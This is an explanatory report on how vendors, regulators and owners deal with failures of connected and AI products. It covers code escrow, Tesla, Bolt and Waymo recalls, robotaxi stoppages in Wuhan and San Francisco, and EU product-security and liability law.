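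Customers can prepare for a vendor's failure through source-code escrow. The vendor deposits its software's human-readable code with an independent company, the escrow agent, and adds each new version. A contract lists the events that allow the code to be released, such as the vendor closing or ending support. If one occurs, the agent gives the code to the customer, who may use it to maintain the product. A careful customer also has the agent check that the deposited code can be turned into a working program.

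Escrow suits a hospital or factory that has its own programmers and can negotiate the contract. A household with one robot could do little with the code, so for consumer products the contract would have to name a recipient such as an owners' association or a repair company. Six Degrees of Robotics recommends that robot makers arrange escrow from the day they start selling. Electrek argues that a car maker's software should become public if the company goes out of business.

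Code alone would not have kept either product working. Whoever takes over a connected product also needs:

- the secret keys that sign updates, because a secure device rejects code without a valid signature;
- control of the server address and certificates that the devices recognise, or a final update that changes them;
- permission to use other companies' software, since Magna and other suppliers wrote much of the Ocean's core code;
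- cloud accounts, customer records and money to pay the monthly bills;
- people who understand the system.

OpenMoxie worked because Embodied could still send an update and its former engineers knew how a server needed to respond to the robot. If the same code had been released from escrow in March 2025, after the servers had closed, most owners could not have installed the update it needed. American Lease took months to get its cars on the road, even with a licence, a contractor and a strong financial motive.

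Making everything public would also create risks. Anyone with an Ocean's signing key could write an update that the car would accept, including one that tampers with the brakes. The key should go to a successor that can keep it secret, even if the rest of the code is open. Lenders may also object, because software is often part of the collateral for their loans and is worth less once anyone can copy it. If they knew about the escrow before making a loan, they could account for that in the interest rate.

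AI products add a running cost that escrow does not cover. A smart lamp's server passes on short messages, but whoever operates a companion robot's server has to run a large model every time a child speaks, or pay another company to do it. Escrowed code also could not replace the staff at 1X who guide its NEO robot through difficult chores.

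## Car recalls, by software and by workshop

A solvent car maker must fix safety defects free of charge, and it can often fix software faults remotely. After a recall in December 2023, Tesla updated 90% of two million cars within four months, but the update may not have fixed the defect. General Motors took about 21 months to deal with half of the newer Chevrolet Bolts in a battery recall. Recall repairs on the Fisker Ocean were slow partly because its maker had gone bankrupt. Tesla's driver assistance and Waymo's robotaxis are AI products, so their recalls are direct evidence of how recalls work for AI. The Bolt's defect did not involve AI, but it is relevant because home robots also run on batteries.

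### From a defect to a free repair

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety in the United States. A recall there usually runs like this:

1. The maker notices a possible defect, or NHTSA starts an investigation after complaints or crashes.
2. The maker decides that the defect affects safety, or NHTSA orders a recall. The maker has five working days from its decision to file a report with NHTSA.
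3. The maker writes to owners. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification procedures*, the letter must describe the defect and the risk, explain how to get the remedy, and state that it is free.
4. The maker repairs the car, replaces it, or refunds the price less an allowance for depreciation. The maker chooses which.
5. The maker tells NHTSA every quarter how many cars it has dealt with. If NHTSA doubts that the remedy works, it can open an inquiry called a recall query.

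Federal recall law in the U.S. Code requires a carmaker to reimburse owners who paid for the repair themselves shortly before the recall. It does not require the maker to compensate owners for losing the use of their car, whether that means a rental, a missed shift or months of restricted driving. A maker may choose to offer a loan car, and owners can sue for more.

Car dealers get better recall terms than owners do. If a recall covers a new car that a dealer has not yet sold, *49 USC 30116* requires the maker either to buy it back or to supply the part that corrects the defect and pay for the installation. The maker must also pay the dealer at least 1% of the price for each month between the notice and the buyback or repair, which is $350 a month on a $35,000 car. Some difference is reasonable, because a dealer earns nothing from an unsold car while most owners can keep driving. But an owner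 who can't safely use the car has much the same loss as the dealer and gets no monthly payment.

Owners have some protection against delay. If the maker has not repaired a car properly within 60 days of the owner bringing it in, that is initial evidence that the maker has taken too long, and it may then have to replace the car or refund the price. However, the 60 days don't start if the owner brings the car in before the repair date in the maker's notice, and a maker that is waiting for parts can give a later date. NHTSA can order the maker to find more parts or repair shops, but only if delay risks serious injury or death and the maker could reasonably go faster.

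### Tesla's two million updates

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver is supposed to keep watching the road. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with the system because its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was an over-the-air update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver's attention.

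By the end of March 2024 Tesla had dealt with 1,821,966 of the cars, or 90%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). By the end of 2025 it had dealt with 98.8%. Owners did not have to book an appointment, and few are likely to have lost more than the installation time.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the update worked, after finding 20 crashes involving updated cars. That number alone is weak evidence, because we can't tell whether crashes became rarer without knowing how far people drove with Autopilot before and after the update. NHTSA's own tests are more worrying for Tesla. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when testers covered the camera inside the car, the warnings began no sooner in an updated car than in one without the update.

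NHTSA also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Opt-in is a poor way to prevent misuse, because the drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot are probably the least likely to turn on a feature that keeps warning them. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had sent out other updates that seemed to address the same problems without including them in the recall. When a maker changes its software every few weeks, safety remedies can be hard to distinguish from ordinary improvements, so owners can't easily tell which updates they need.

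The update reached nearly every car in a few months. As of December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening its query into whether the update worked, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

Some software recalls do help. In some 2023 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, excess voltage could damage a circuit board and disable the power steering. Tesla began releasing a software fix in October 2023 and declared a recall in February 2025. Jiemian News' *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that complaints fell markedly after the update and that NHTSA therefore closed its investigation in June 2026. NHTSA could settle this case but not the one about driver inattention, perhaps partly because complaints of lost steering are much easier to count than lapses in attention.

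### Waiting for a Bolt battery

The Chevrolet Bolt is an electric car made by General Motors (GM). Some of its battery cells had two manufacturing faults at once, a torn anode tab and a folded separator, and could catch fire. In August 2021, GM extended an existing recall to all the remaining Bolts it had built (General Motors, 2021). It promised new battery modules at an extra cost of about $1 billion, but did not have enough of them.

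While they waited, owners had to change how they used the car. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Safety Recall N212343883*, General Motors told owners of 2019 Bolts to charge to no more than 90%, to keep at least about 70 miles of range, to park outside straight after charging, and not to charge indoors overnight. According to Green Car Reports, GM had also asked Bolt drivers for many months to park 50 feet from other vehicles, which is hard to do in a city. Many owners with a garage had put their charger in it, as InsideEVs noted, so they could not simply charge outside.

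The official range of a 2019 Bolt was 238 miles. An owner who followed the advice to charge to 90%, or 214 miles, and keep 70 miles in reserve could use 144 miles, about 40% less than the official range.

GM later offered these owners an interim software update, which a dealer had to install. It capped charging at 80%, or about 190 miles of range, but owners could use all of that range and park and charge indoors again. GM also offered them courtesy transport, which the recall statute did not require.

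Owners waited a long time for repairs. GM had replaced no batteries in the 2017–2019 cars by the end of September 2021, and it reached the halfway point around April 2022, about eight months after it began notifying owners. For the 2020–2022 cars, it had dealt with 40 of 52,414 by the end of 2021 and half by the middle of 2023.

By then the remedy for many of the newer cars had changed from a new battery to diagnostic software. According to a letter from General Motors (2023), a dealer would install the software in about one to four hours. The software capped charging at 80% for the next 6,214 miles, or about six months for someone who drives 1,000 miles a month, then restored the full charge automatically if it found no problem. If it found one, the dealer would replace the faulty module. Justia's *CHEVROLET BOLT EV 2021* (2024) records that GM recalled 107 of the cars again in October 2024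 because the software might have failed to install.

The same letter offered owners a $1,400 prepaid card if they had the software installed by the end of 2023 and gave up certain legal claims. Spread over 21 months of waiting, that is $67 a month, about a fifth of what a dealer would get each month for an unsold $35,000 car. Owners who chose to wait for the class action got a decision on 22 December 2025, when a federal judge gave final approval to a $150 million settlement. The fund also pays for administration and legal costs, according to Keller Rohrback, one of the owners' law firms. Even before those costs, the whole fund divided equally among the roughly 110,000 cars in the two recalls would be less than $1,400 per car.

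### How many cars get the remedy

The quarterly reports allow a fairly direct comparison. The Bolt figures come from NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 21V560* (2026) and *Recall Annual Report 21V650* (2025).

| Recall | Cars | Done by first report | Done a year later | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autosteer | 2,031,220 | 89.7% | 98.4% | 98.8% (end of 2025) |
| Bolt, 2017–2019 | 57,414 | 0% | 76.4% | 93.0% (mid-2026) |
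| Bolt, 2020–2022 | 52,414 | 0.1% | 28.3% | 95.6% (September 2025) |

Tesla was far quicker, but its lead in the final column is partly due to how the two companies counted their cars. GM reported that about 3,000 of the older Bolts had been scrapped, stolen or exported, and it has dealt with 98% of the rest. Tesla reported no such cars, although some of its two million must have been scrapped.

The Bolt recall was also unusually successful for a workshop recall, because owners faced a fire risk and could get either a new battery or $1,400. The usual completion rate is roughly two-thirds to three-quarters, according to older US government figures. A small GM recall for badly sealed battery enclosures fits that range, with 603 of 797 cars (76%) dealt with after nine quarters, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 22V771* (2025). Another Tesla software recall, for a warning about an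 unlatched hood, had reached 99.3% of 1.8 million cars by mid-2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

A high completion rate is worth less if the remedy only partly works. Suppose a software update reaches every car on the first day but removes only half the risk. Over three years, each car then carries as much risk as 18 months without any remedy. A workshop repair that removes all the risk, but takes 12 months on average and never reaches a tenth of the cars, leaves

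0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 36 = 14.4 months

of full risk per car. The slow repair is safer overall, unless the software removes more than 60% of the risk. Doing both is better still. If the update halves the risk until the workshop repair is done, the total falls to 7.2 months. GM's interim update for the 2019 Bolt was a remedy of this kind, though it came late.

The quickest way to reduce a risk by software is often to switch something off or limit it, as GM did with the top 20% of the Bolt's charge. Owners paid for the range they lost, but the recall statute has no rule for a partial refund when a repaired car can do less than before. A software remedy can therefore take almost none of an owner's time and still remove something valuable, though a driver who never needs more than 100 miles of range would lose nothing.

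### People who drive for a living

A recall costs a working driver more than a commuter because the car is in use all day. A hypothetical ride-hail driver who owns a 2019 Bolt and covers 180 miles in a shift can normally do so on one overnight charge. GM's limits cut the range to 144 miles, so the driver has to stop to charge mid-shift. If that takes 45 minutes and the driver's time is worth $20 an hour, the loss is $15 a day, or $75 in a five-day week. Over 35 weeks, roughly the wait until GM had repaired half of the older cars, the loss comes to $2,625. A commuter with a 40-mile round trip would lose no working time under the same limits.

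NHTSA's completion reports count cars, so they don't show how many drivers were in this position or what they lost. Courtesy transport may not have helped them much, because ride-hail companies generally approve particular cars and a driver can't immediately start work in a loan car.

Within 24 hours of receiving a recall notice, or 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 of its cars, a rental company must stop renting out the affected cars until they are fixed. If no remedy is available yet but the notice describes a temporary change that removes the danger, the company can make that change and keep renting out the cars. Private owners may keep driving an unrepaired car. The rule makes renters safer, and a renter whose company has spare cars may lose nothing. But if most of the fleet is one model, as at American Lease with its Fisker Oceans, a recall without a quick remedy could leave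 hundreds of drivers with no car to rent. They would stop paying rent, though, while an owner with a loan would still have to make the payments.

### Waymo's school buses and roadworks

A recall by software should work best at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo owns all the cars in its fleet, so it can update every one without having to ask or notify other owners.

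In the autumn of 2025 Waymo cars began driving past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely over the air in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car that had stopped for a bus could wrongly determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

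The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It formally decided on a recall on 2 December, by which time its completion rate, as measured in the table, was already 100%.

The Austin school district in Texas reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure the cars would obey the law. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles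 Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

Waymo has argued that its updated cars handle school buses better than human drivers do, and it reported no collisions linked to the original fault. If that is right, taking the cars off the road near schools could make children less safe, because human drivers would replace the cars. However, NHTSA is asking whether the remedy worked, and a car that drives better than the average person can still have a fault its maker said it had fixed. In one Austin case, the car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

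A second recall shows that Waymo can restrict where its cars drive while it works on a lasting fix. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past closure signs into motorway roadworks in Phoenix. The company restricted motorway driving, made some changes and then lifted the restrictions. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. The next day Waymo restricted motorway driving again, this time until it had found the causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that new software began to reach the 3,871 affected cars on 16 June. Motorway trips began to resume on 25 June, 37 days after they stopped.

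During those weeks passengers could still get a ride, but some trips, such as those to an airport, presumably took longer. Waymo had limited the use of its cars to reduce a risk, and because it owned them, it lost fares. A maker that has already sold its cars loses less by restricting them and has less reason to lift the restriction quickly.

After an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of road on 20 April, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps the same day. An NHTSA recall acknowledgement (2026) lists these changes as an interim remedy, with a permanent one still under development.

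### Cruise's suspension and its workers

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars.

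The recall was a small job because Cruise owned the cars and only had to change how they behaved after a collision. But new software could not restore the company's permits or regulators' trust. Cruise soon let go contract workers who had supported the fleet, and in December 2023 it laid off about 900 employees, roughly a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service a year later, and in February 2025 Cruise cut about half of the remaining jobs.

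The December layoffs came less than two months after the service stopped, but the crash doesn't explain all of these losses, since Cruise had been losing a great deal of money for years. Cleaners and charging staff depend on the cars being on the road as much as passengers do, and a recall gives them no remedy.

### A care robot recalled for three weeks

A home robot in the United States would normally come under the Consumer Product Safety Commission instead of NHTSA, unless it counts as a medical device. The remedies it can order are again repair, replacement or refund. The company must also cover reasonable costs of obtaining the remedy, such as postage, but it need not compensate the owner for the work the robot would have done in the meantime.

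In a hypothetical case, a receptionist lives with her father, who can't stand up without help. Their robot helps him out of his chair, brings his lunch and does the laundry, about three hours' work a day. Its maker finds that an arm joint can slip under load, recalls the robot and keeps it for 21 days.

For the first two days the daughter can't find a carer, so she stays at home and loses $160 in wages each day. For the other 19 days she pays a carer $30 an hour for two hours a day and does the third hour herself in the evening.

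| Cost to the household | Amount |
|---|---|
| Two days' lost wages | $320 |
| Carer, 19 days × 2 hours × $30 | $1,140 |
| Total | $1,460 |
| Daughter's unpaid evening work | 19 hours |

The maker covers only the repair and shipping, so the household recovers none of the $1,460. If the household rents the robot for $499 a month, the price of 1X's NEO, a refund for the 21 days would be about $349. The father may also be worse off in ways the table leaves out, for example if the carer can come only in the morning and he has to stay in his chair all afternoon.

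Now suppose that on the first day the maker sends an update that stops the robot from lifting people, and the robot stays in the house until a new joint is ready. It can still bring lunch and do the laundry. If a carer is available for an hour a day to help the father move, the household pays $630 over the three weeks, less than half of what it would pay with the robot away for repair. But a family that bought the robot mainly for lifting would save very little. The update also has to work, because a robot that still sometimes lifts people, like a Waymo car that still sometimes passes a stopped school bus, would be more dangerous than one in a repair shop.

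Much of a three-week absence could be time spent waiting for a part. If the maker disabled lifting at once, but collected the robot only once the joint was in stock and kept it for two days, the household would need full cover only for those two days. If the maker had 10,000 robots to repair and parts for 500 a week, the last household would still wait 20 weeks for its new joint. If that household paid for an hour of care a day while it waited, it would spend $4,200.

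## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in the street

When a robotaxi loses its link to the company or meets something its software can't handle, the software usually stops the car. It has only seconds to respond, whereas a maker recalling a robot has days or weeks to decide what the machine should stop doing. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu, a Chinese technology company, stopped on roads in Wuhan. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars held up traffic while they waited for responses from remote staff.

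### More than 100 cars in Wuhan

Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer cited by GDN Online said at least 100 cars were involved. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that Lu Guanggu's robotaxi stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. Customer service did not answer. After half an hour, a recorded message in the car said the cause was a "network issue". The 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

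Other passengers got different results from the emergency button. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes one who was told on screen that staff would come within five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the button, reached a person within seconds, and got out after being offered a refund. Another passenger pressed it several times, but the system hung up each time, and it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

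Customer service seems to have known little more than the passengers did. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that a representative asked for a vehicle number and claimed not to know of a wider failure. Looking up cars one at a time works when a single car has a fault, but a hundred cars had the same problem that night.

*Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside the cars and that some could not open the doors. The time fits Lu's account, but the claim about the doors is doubtful because the police and two passengers said the doors worked.

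### A cause that nobody has published

Police blamed a suspected system failure. Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the findings of its investigation, but neither it nor Baidu appears to have given a fuller explanation since. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. The "network" explanations that passengers heard fit his view, but they don't explain why the link failed or why losing it left cars standing in traffic.

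In Baidu's *Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the chief executive, Robin Li, mentioned only "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" and called the service's safety record industry-leading. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a summary of the company's third-quarter results, covers robotaxi progress in Shenzhen, Dubai, London and Hong Kong but not in Wuhan, where Apollo Go has its largest driverless operation in China. Amazon and CrowdStrike both published step-by-step accounts of their failures, so other companies could check their own systems for the same mistakes, but Baidu's competitors have no such account to use.

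Baidu's outage led to restrictions on its rivals too. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says that China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April. Companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities, though Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running. China has since resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

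In Wuhan, customer service confirmed on 1 April that Apollo Go had stopped taking passengers anywhere in the city. Wang was told that service had resumed, but the later reports contradict this. The cars came back in early August, in three districts away from the busiest roads. FintecDaily reports that users in one of these districts waited a long time without getting a car.

### Where a car should stop

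A robotaxi that stops when something goes wrong is following what engineers call a minimal-risk strategy. This is usually sensible for a single car, because a stationary car can't run anyone over, traffic can use the next lane, and a recovery crew can reach it quickly.

When a hundred cars stop, they may also block the next lane and the road that drivers would take to get round the jam. Crews also run short. If ten crews each need 20 minutes to reach and move a car, they clear 30 an hour. The last of the 100 cars then waits more than three hours, compared with 20 minutes for a single stopped car, and the wait is longer if the crews are stuck in the same traffic.

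In a better design, the car's response would depend on what has failed. A car whose cameras or brakes have failed may have to stop where it is. If it has lost only its connection, its cameras and steering still work, so it should be able to pull over or leave the ring road at the next exit. Zhu thinks the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over. Lu's car eventually left the main carriageway, but only after the emergency system responded, which suggests that it could still drive and was waiting for an instruction.

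Working this way requires enough computing power, maps and software on board to finish a short drive alone. The hybrid robots that keep their balance when the cloud is out of reach split work between machine and cloud in the same way, but a robotaxi also needs a sensible place to go. It should also tolerate losing its connection for a few seconds, or a brief network fault could send the whole fleet to the kerb at once.

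Pulling over can also be dangerous, as when the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and stopping can endanger the passenger. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a man who sat in an immobilised Waymo for about ten minutes in May 2026 while two vandals shattered the windscreen. He couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. Cars that refuse to drive at people protect pedestrians, but a passenger under attack needs a human who can answer immediately.

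China is preparing a mandatory standard that covers lost connections. 凤凰网's column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says the version submitted for approval in June requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. The industry ministry had published a draft for comment in February, before the Wuhan stoppage, so the stoppage did not prompt the standard, though it may have sped it up.

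### San Francisco and the queue for remote help

The San Francisco power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes request confirmation from the company before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. The company could not answer the requests fast enough, although the cars' sensors and connection were working.

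Waymo didn't publish the number of requests, staff numbers or waiting times, so the figures in this example are invented. If 20 people answer requests from a fleet of 600 cars, and each answer takes 30 seconds, they can handle 40 requests a minute.

On a normal evening, each of the 600 cars requests help once an hour. That makes 10 requests a minute and leaves most of the staff idle. In the blackout, each car reaches a junction where it needs help after every five minutes of driving. If all the cars were moving, they would send 120 requests a minute, three times what the staff can answer, so a queue builds up.

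It stops growing when the cars still driving send only 40 requests a minute. That takes 200 cars, since 200 ÷ 5 = 40. The other 400 are standing at junctions, and at 40 answers a minute each waits about ten minutes. A car then drives for five minutes and waits for another ten. In general, if each driving car sends r requests a minute and the staff can answer m, then once a queue has formed

cars standing still = N − m ÷ r

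where N is the size of the fleet. The backlog doesn't build up gradually as conditions worsen. Up to one request per car every 15 minutes, the 20 people can just about keep up. Beyond that, cars begin to accumulate at junctions, and each one may create the sort of confusing traffic that makes the next car ask for help.

The company could hire more people, but it would need at least 60 in this example, and 40 of them would have nothing to do until the next blackout. Waymo chose mainly to cut the number of requests. It had set up the confirmation checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and said it was now adapting them to its current scale. Smart Cities Dive reported that by January 2026 Waymo was rolling out an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. If that reduced requests in the example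 to one every 20 minutes from each car, 30 would arrive each minute and the same 20 people could handle them.

Skipping these confirmations removes a check that was meant to catch mistakes. If one crossing in a thousand went wrong without it, 7,000 crossings in a day would produce about seven errors. Waymo hasn't said how often its staff overruled a car, and outsiders would need that figure to judge whether the change was safe. Whatever the figure is, a time limit would help. A car that has waited two minutes could move out of the way and park, if it can do so safely, so that a slow answer delays the passenger but doesn't block a junction.

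Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. The company says it did this as the city was urging people to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called a Waymo chief executive that Saturday to ask for the cars' immediate removal, after hearing that they were making traffic worse and obstructing emergency vehicles. The San Francisco Standard (2025) therefore suggests that Waymo may have acted at his request. Lurie wanted a direct line to the company during emergencies, and a city supervisor planned to call for a hearing. Waymo promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for emergency crews.

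### The Fourth of July

Another stoppage happened seven months later, while the traffic lights were working. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in San Francisco's Presidio district after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Some ran out of power in the queue and needed a tow. They blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026). Waiting is a poor fallback for a car with a nearly flat battery, because remote staff can't move it once the battery has died.

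The December changes dealt mainly with dark traffic signals, but this time the problem was crowds and heavy traffic. In a letter to California's transport secretary, Lurie asked for a "prove it before you deploy it" approach that would require the company to show it can keep people moving when cars break down. Waymo replied that it had served other large events successfully, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl. Those events are fair evidence that crowds alone don't always stop its cars, but they don't rule out blocked streets at a future event.

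### Who paid for the stoppages

Apollo Go offered Lu the ride for free, another free trip and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each, about $6 in total. Lu thought this was too little for the lost time and distress. People in other vehicles had no contract with the company, and none of the accounts of either night mentions a payment to them.

Other people probably lost much more time in total than the passengers did. If each of 100 stopped cars carried a passenger who lost 100 minutes, the passengers lost about 170 hours in total. If each car also delayed 200 other people by ten minutes, they lost more than 3,300 hours. Delays to emergency crews could matter more than either total, because a few minutes can decide whether an ambulance arrives in time. Nobody has published a count of the emergency vehicles held up in San Francisco or of any harm that followed.

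Baidu lost fares during the four-month suspension. Its cars in Wuhan have averaged up to 20 rides a day each, so the 100 or so that stopped could have provided as many as 250,000 rides in that time. This loss gives the company a strong reason to avoid another stoppage, though it came from the suspension and not from any duty to repay the people who were delayed.

Since 18 August, Apollo Go's user terms have listed network failures, power failures and hacking as known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride, FintecDaily reports. By contrast, a draft road traffic law that China's legislature began considering a week later would penalise the manufacturer or importer for traffic offences committed while a car is driving itself, unless the company can prove that the self-driving system was not involved. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law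 Reform* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes the proposal to the stoppage.

### Human drivers as the fallback

On the night of the San Francisco power cut, five Waymos crowded one man's street corner. His Uber driver "had to swerve through them to pick me up", he told Fortune (2025). *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars freezing mid-ride across the city, so their passengers presumably needed a human driver too.

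Human drivers can cover for a stopped fleet only if there are enough of them with time to spare. Suppose they normally have a passenger for 60% of their working time and could manage 80% in an emergency. They could then carry a third more people than usual. The result depends on how much of the city's demand the robotaxis had been serving:

| Robotaxis' normal share of rides | Rides that human drivers could cover if the fleet stopped |
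|---|---|
| 10% | All, with capacity to spare |
| 25% | All, with none to spare |
| 40% | 80% |
| 70% | 40% |

These figures assume clear roads. If the stopped cars doubled the time every trip took, human drivers could complete only half as many trips, and even a city with a 10% robotaxi share could serve just 60% of its passengers.

Wuhan is probably near the top of the table. A hundred cars giving 20 rides each provide 2,000 rides a day in a city of more than 13 million people. Wuhan then managed for four months without any Apollo Go cars. San Francisco may be further down, since Waymo has concentrated much of its fleet in a few American cities. Ranking the cities reliably would require a current count of the taxi and ride-hail drivers working in each one at the hours when a failure would matter. The number of registered drivers is a poor substitute, because many of them rarely drive.

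The number of available drivers also falls over time if robotaxis take their work. A part-time driver who still has a suitable car can switch on an app and start within minutes. One who has sold the car and let the insurance and licence lapse may need weeks to return, which is too long to help during a blackout. In 2024 Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs, and regulators froze new approvals for several months to calm them. The protesters wanted to protect drivers' income, but slowing the fleet's growth also leaves a city with more drivers to call on when the robotaxis stop.

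## What the law already requires of vendors

Vendors decided much of what customers received after these failures. Baidu offered vouchers, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, and Eight Sleep built Backup Mode. Vendors also have legal duties, which go furthest in the European Union. EU law will soon require most makers of connected products to supply security updates for at least five years, and it already lets consumers claim a refund from the shop when a connected product stops working too early. But EU law gives almost nothing to a self-employed person who loses a day's income in an outage.

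The main rules, with their dates as of early December 2026, are:

| Law | Applies from | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU sale-of-goods and digital-content directives | 1 January 2022 | Consumers can claim repair, a price cut or a refund |
| UK product security rules | 29 April 2024 | Makers must state how long security updates will last |
| UK critical third parties regime | 1 January 2025 | Regulators can supervise key suppliers to finance |
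| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | 17 January 2025 | Banks and insurers must plan for a supplier's failure |
| EU Data Act | 12 September 2025 | Cloud customers can switch provider |
| EU right-to-repair directive | 31 July 2026 | Makers must repair certain products |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 (reporting), 11 December 2027 (most other duties) | Makers must report incidents and supply security updates |
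| EU Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Makers of software and AI are liable for injury and damage |

An EU regulation, such as the Cyber Resilience Act, binds companies directly. A directive requires each member country to pass its own law, so details vary by country.

### Five years of security updates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most hardware and software that connects to another device or a network. It also covers the vendor's own cloud software if the product needs it to perform any of its functions. The servers behind a smart bed's controls would therefore count as part of the bed. A phone app that needs its maker's server is covered in the same way, but a chatbot available only through a website is probably not. General cloud services such as AWS come under a separate EU law, and cars and medical devices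 have their own rules.

For products that reach the EU market from 11 December 2027, a maker must:

- fix security flaws throughout a support period that reflects how long people can be expected to use the product, and lasts at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter;
- supply the fixes free of charge, and keep each one available for at least ten years;
- tell buyers, at the time of purchase, the month and year in which support ends;
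- let users postpone security updates and turn off automatic installation, where this applies to the product;
- separate security updates from new features where that is technically feasible;
- protect the product's essential and basic functions, including after an incident.

The Act's support period covers security fixes, but it doesn't promise that the product will keep working. A robot maker could fix flaws in the robot's Wi-Fi software for five years but shut down its conversation service after two, and nothing in the Act clearly forbids this. The duty to protect basic functions comes closest, since it could mean that a bed must still change temperature when its servers are down. But the only example in the text is defence against attacks that flood a system with traffic, and each maker decides how the duty applies through its own risk assessment. The broader reading is untested because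 the duty has not yet taken effect.

Products already on the market before that date are exempt from these requirements unless the maker later modifies them substantially. Most connected devices now in European homes will therefore never have a guaranteed support period under the Act.

If a company is shutting down and can no longer comply with the Act, it must warn the authorities before it closes and, as far as it can, its users. Embodied's notice to Moxie owners in December 2024 would probably have met this standard. The Act does not require a closing company to keep its servers running, release its code or refund anyone.

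Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €2 billion in sales, that is €50 million. The money doesn't go to customers, though consumer groups can bring collective actions over breaches that harm consumers. Fines also do little to deter a maker that is already bankrupt.

### Reporting an incident within a day

The Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced, and they cover older products too. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) still gives December 2027 as the start date for the rest of the Act, so the EU's recent efforts to simplify its digital laws had not changed that date by September.

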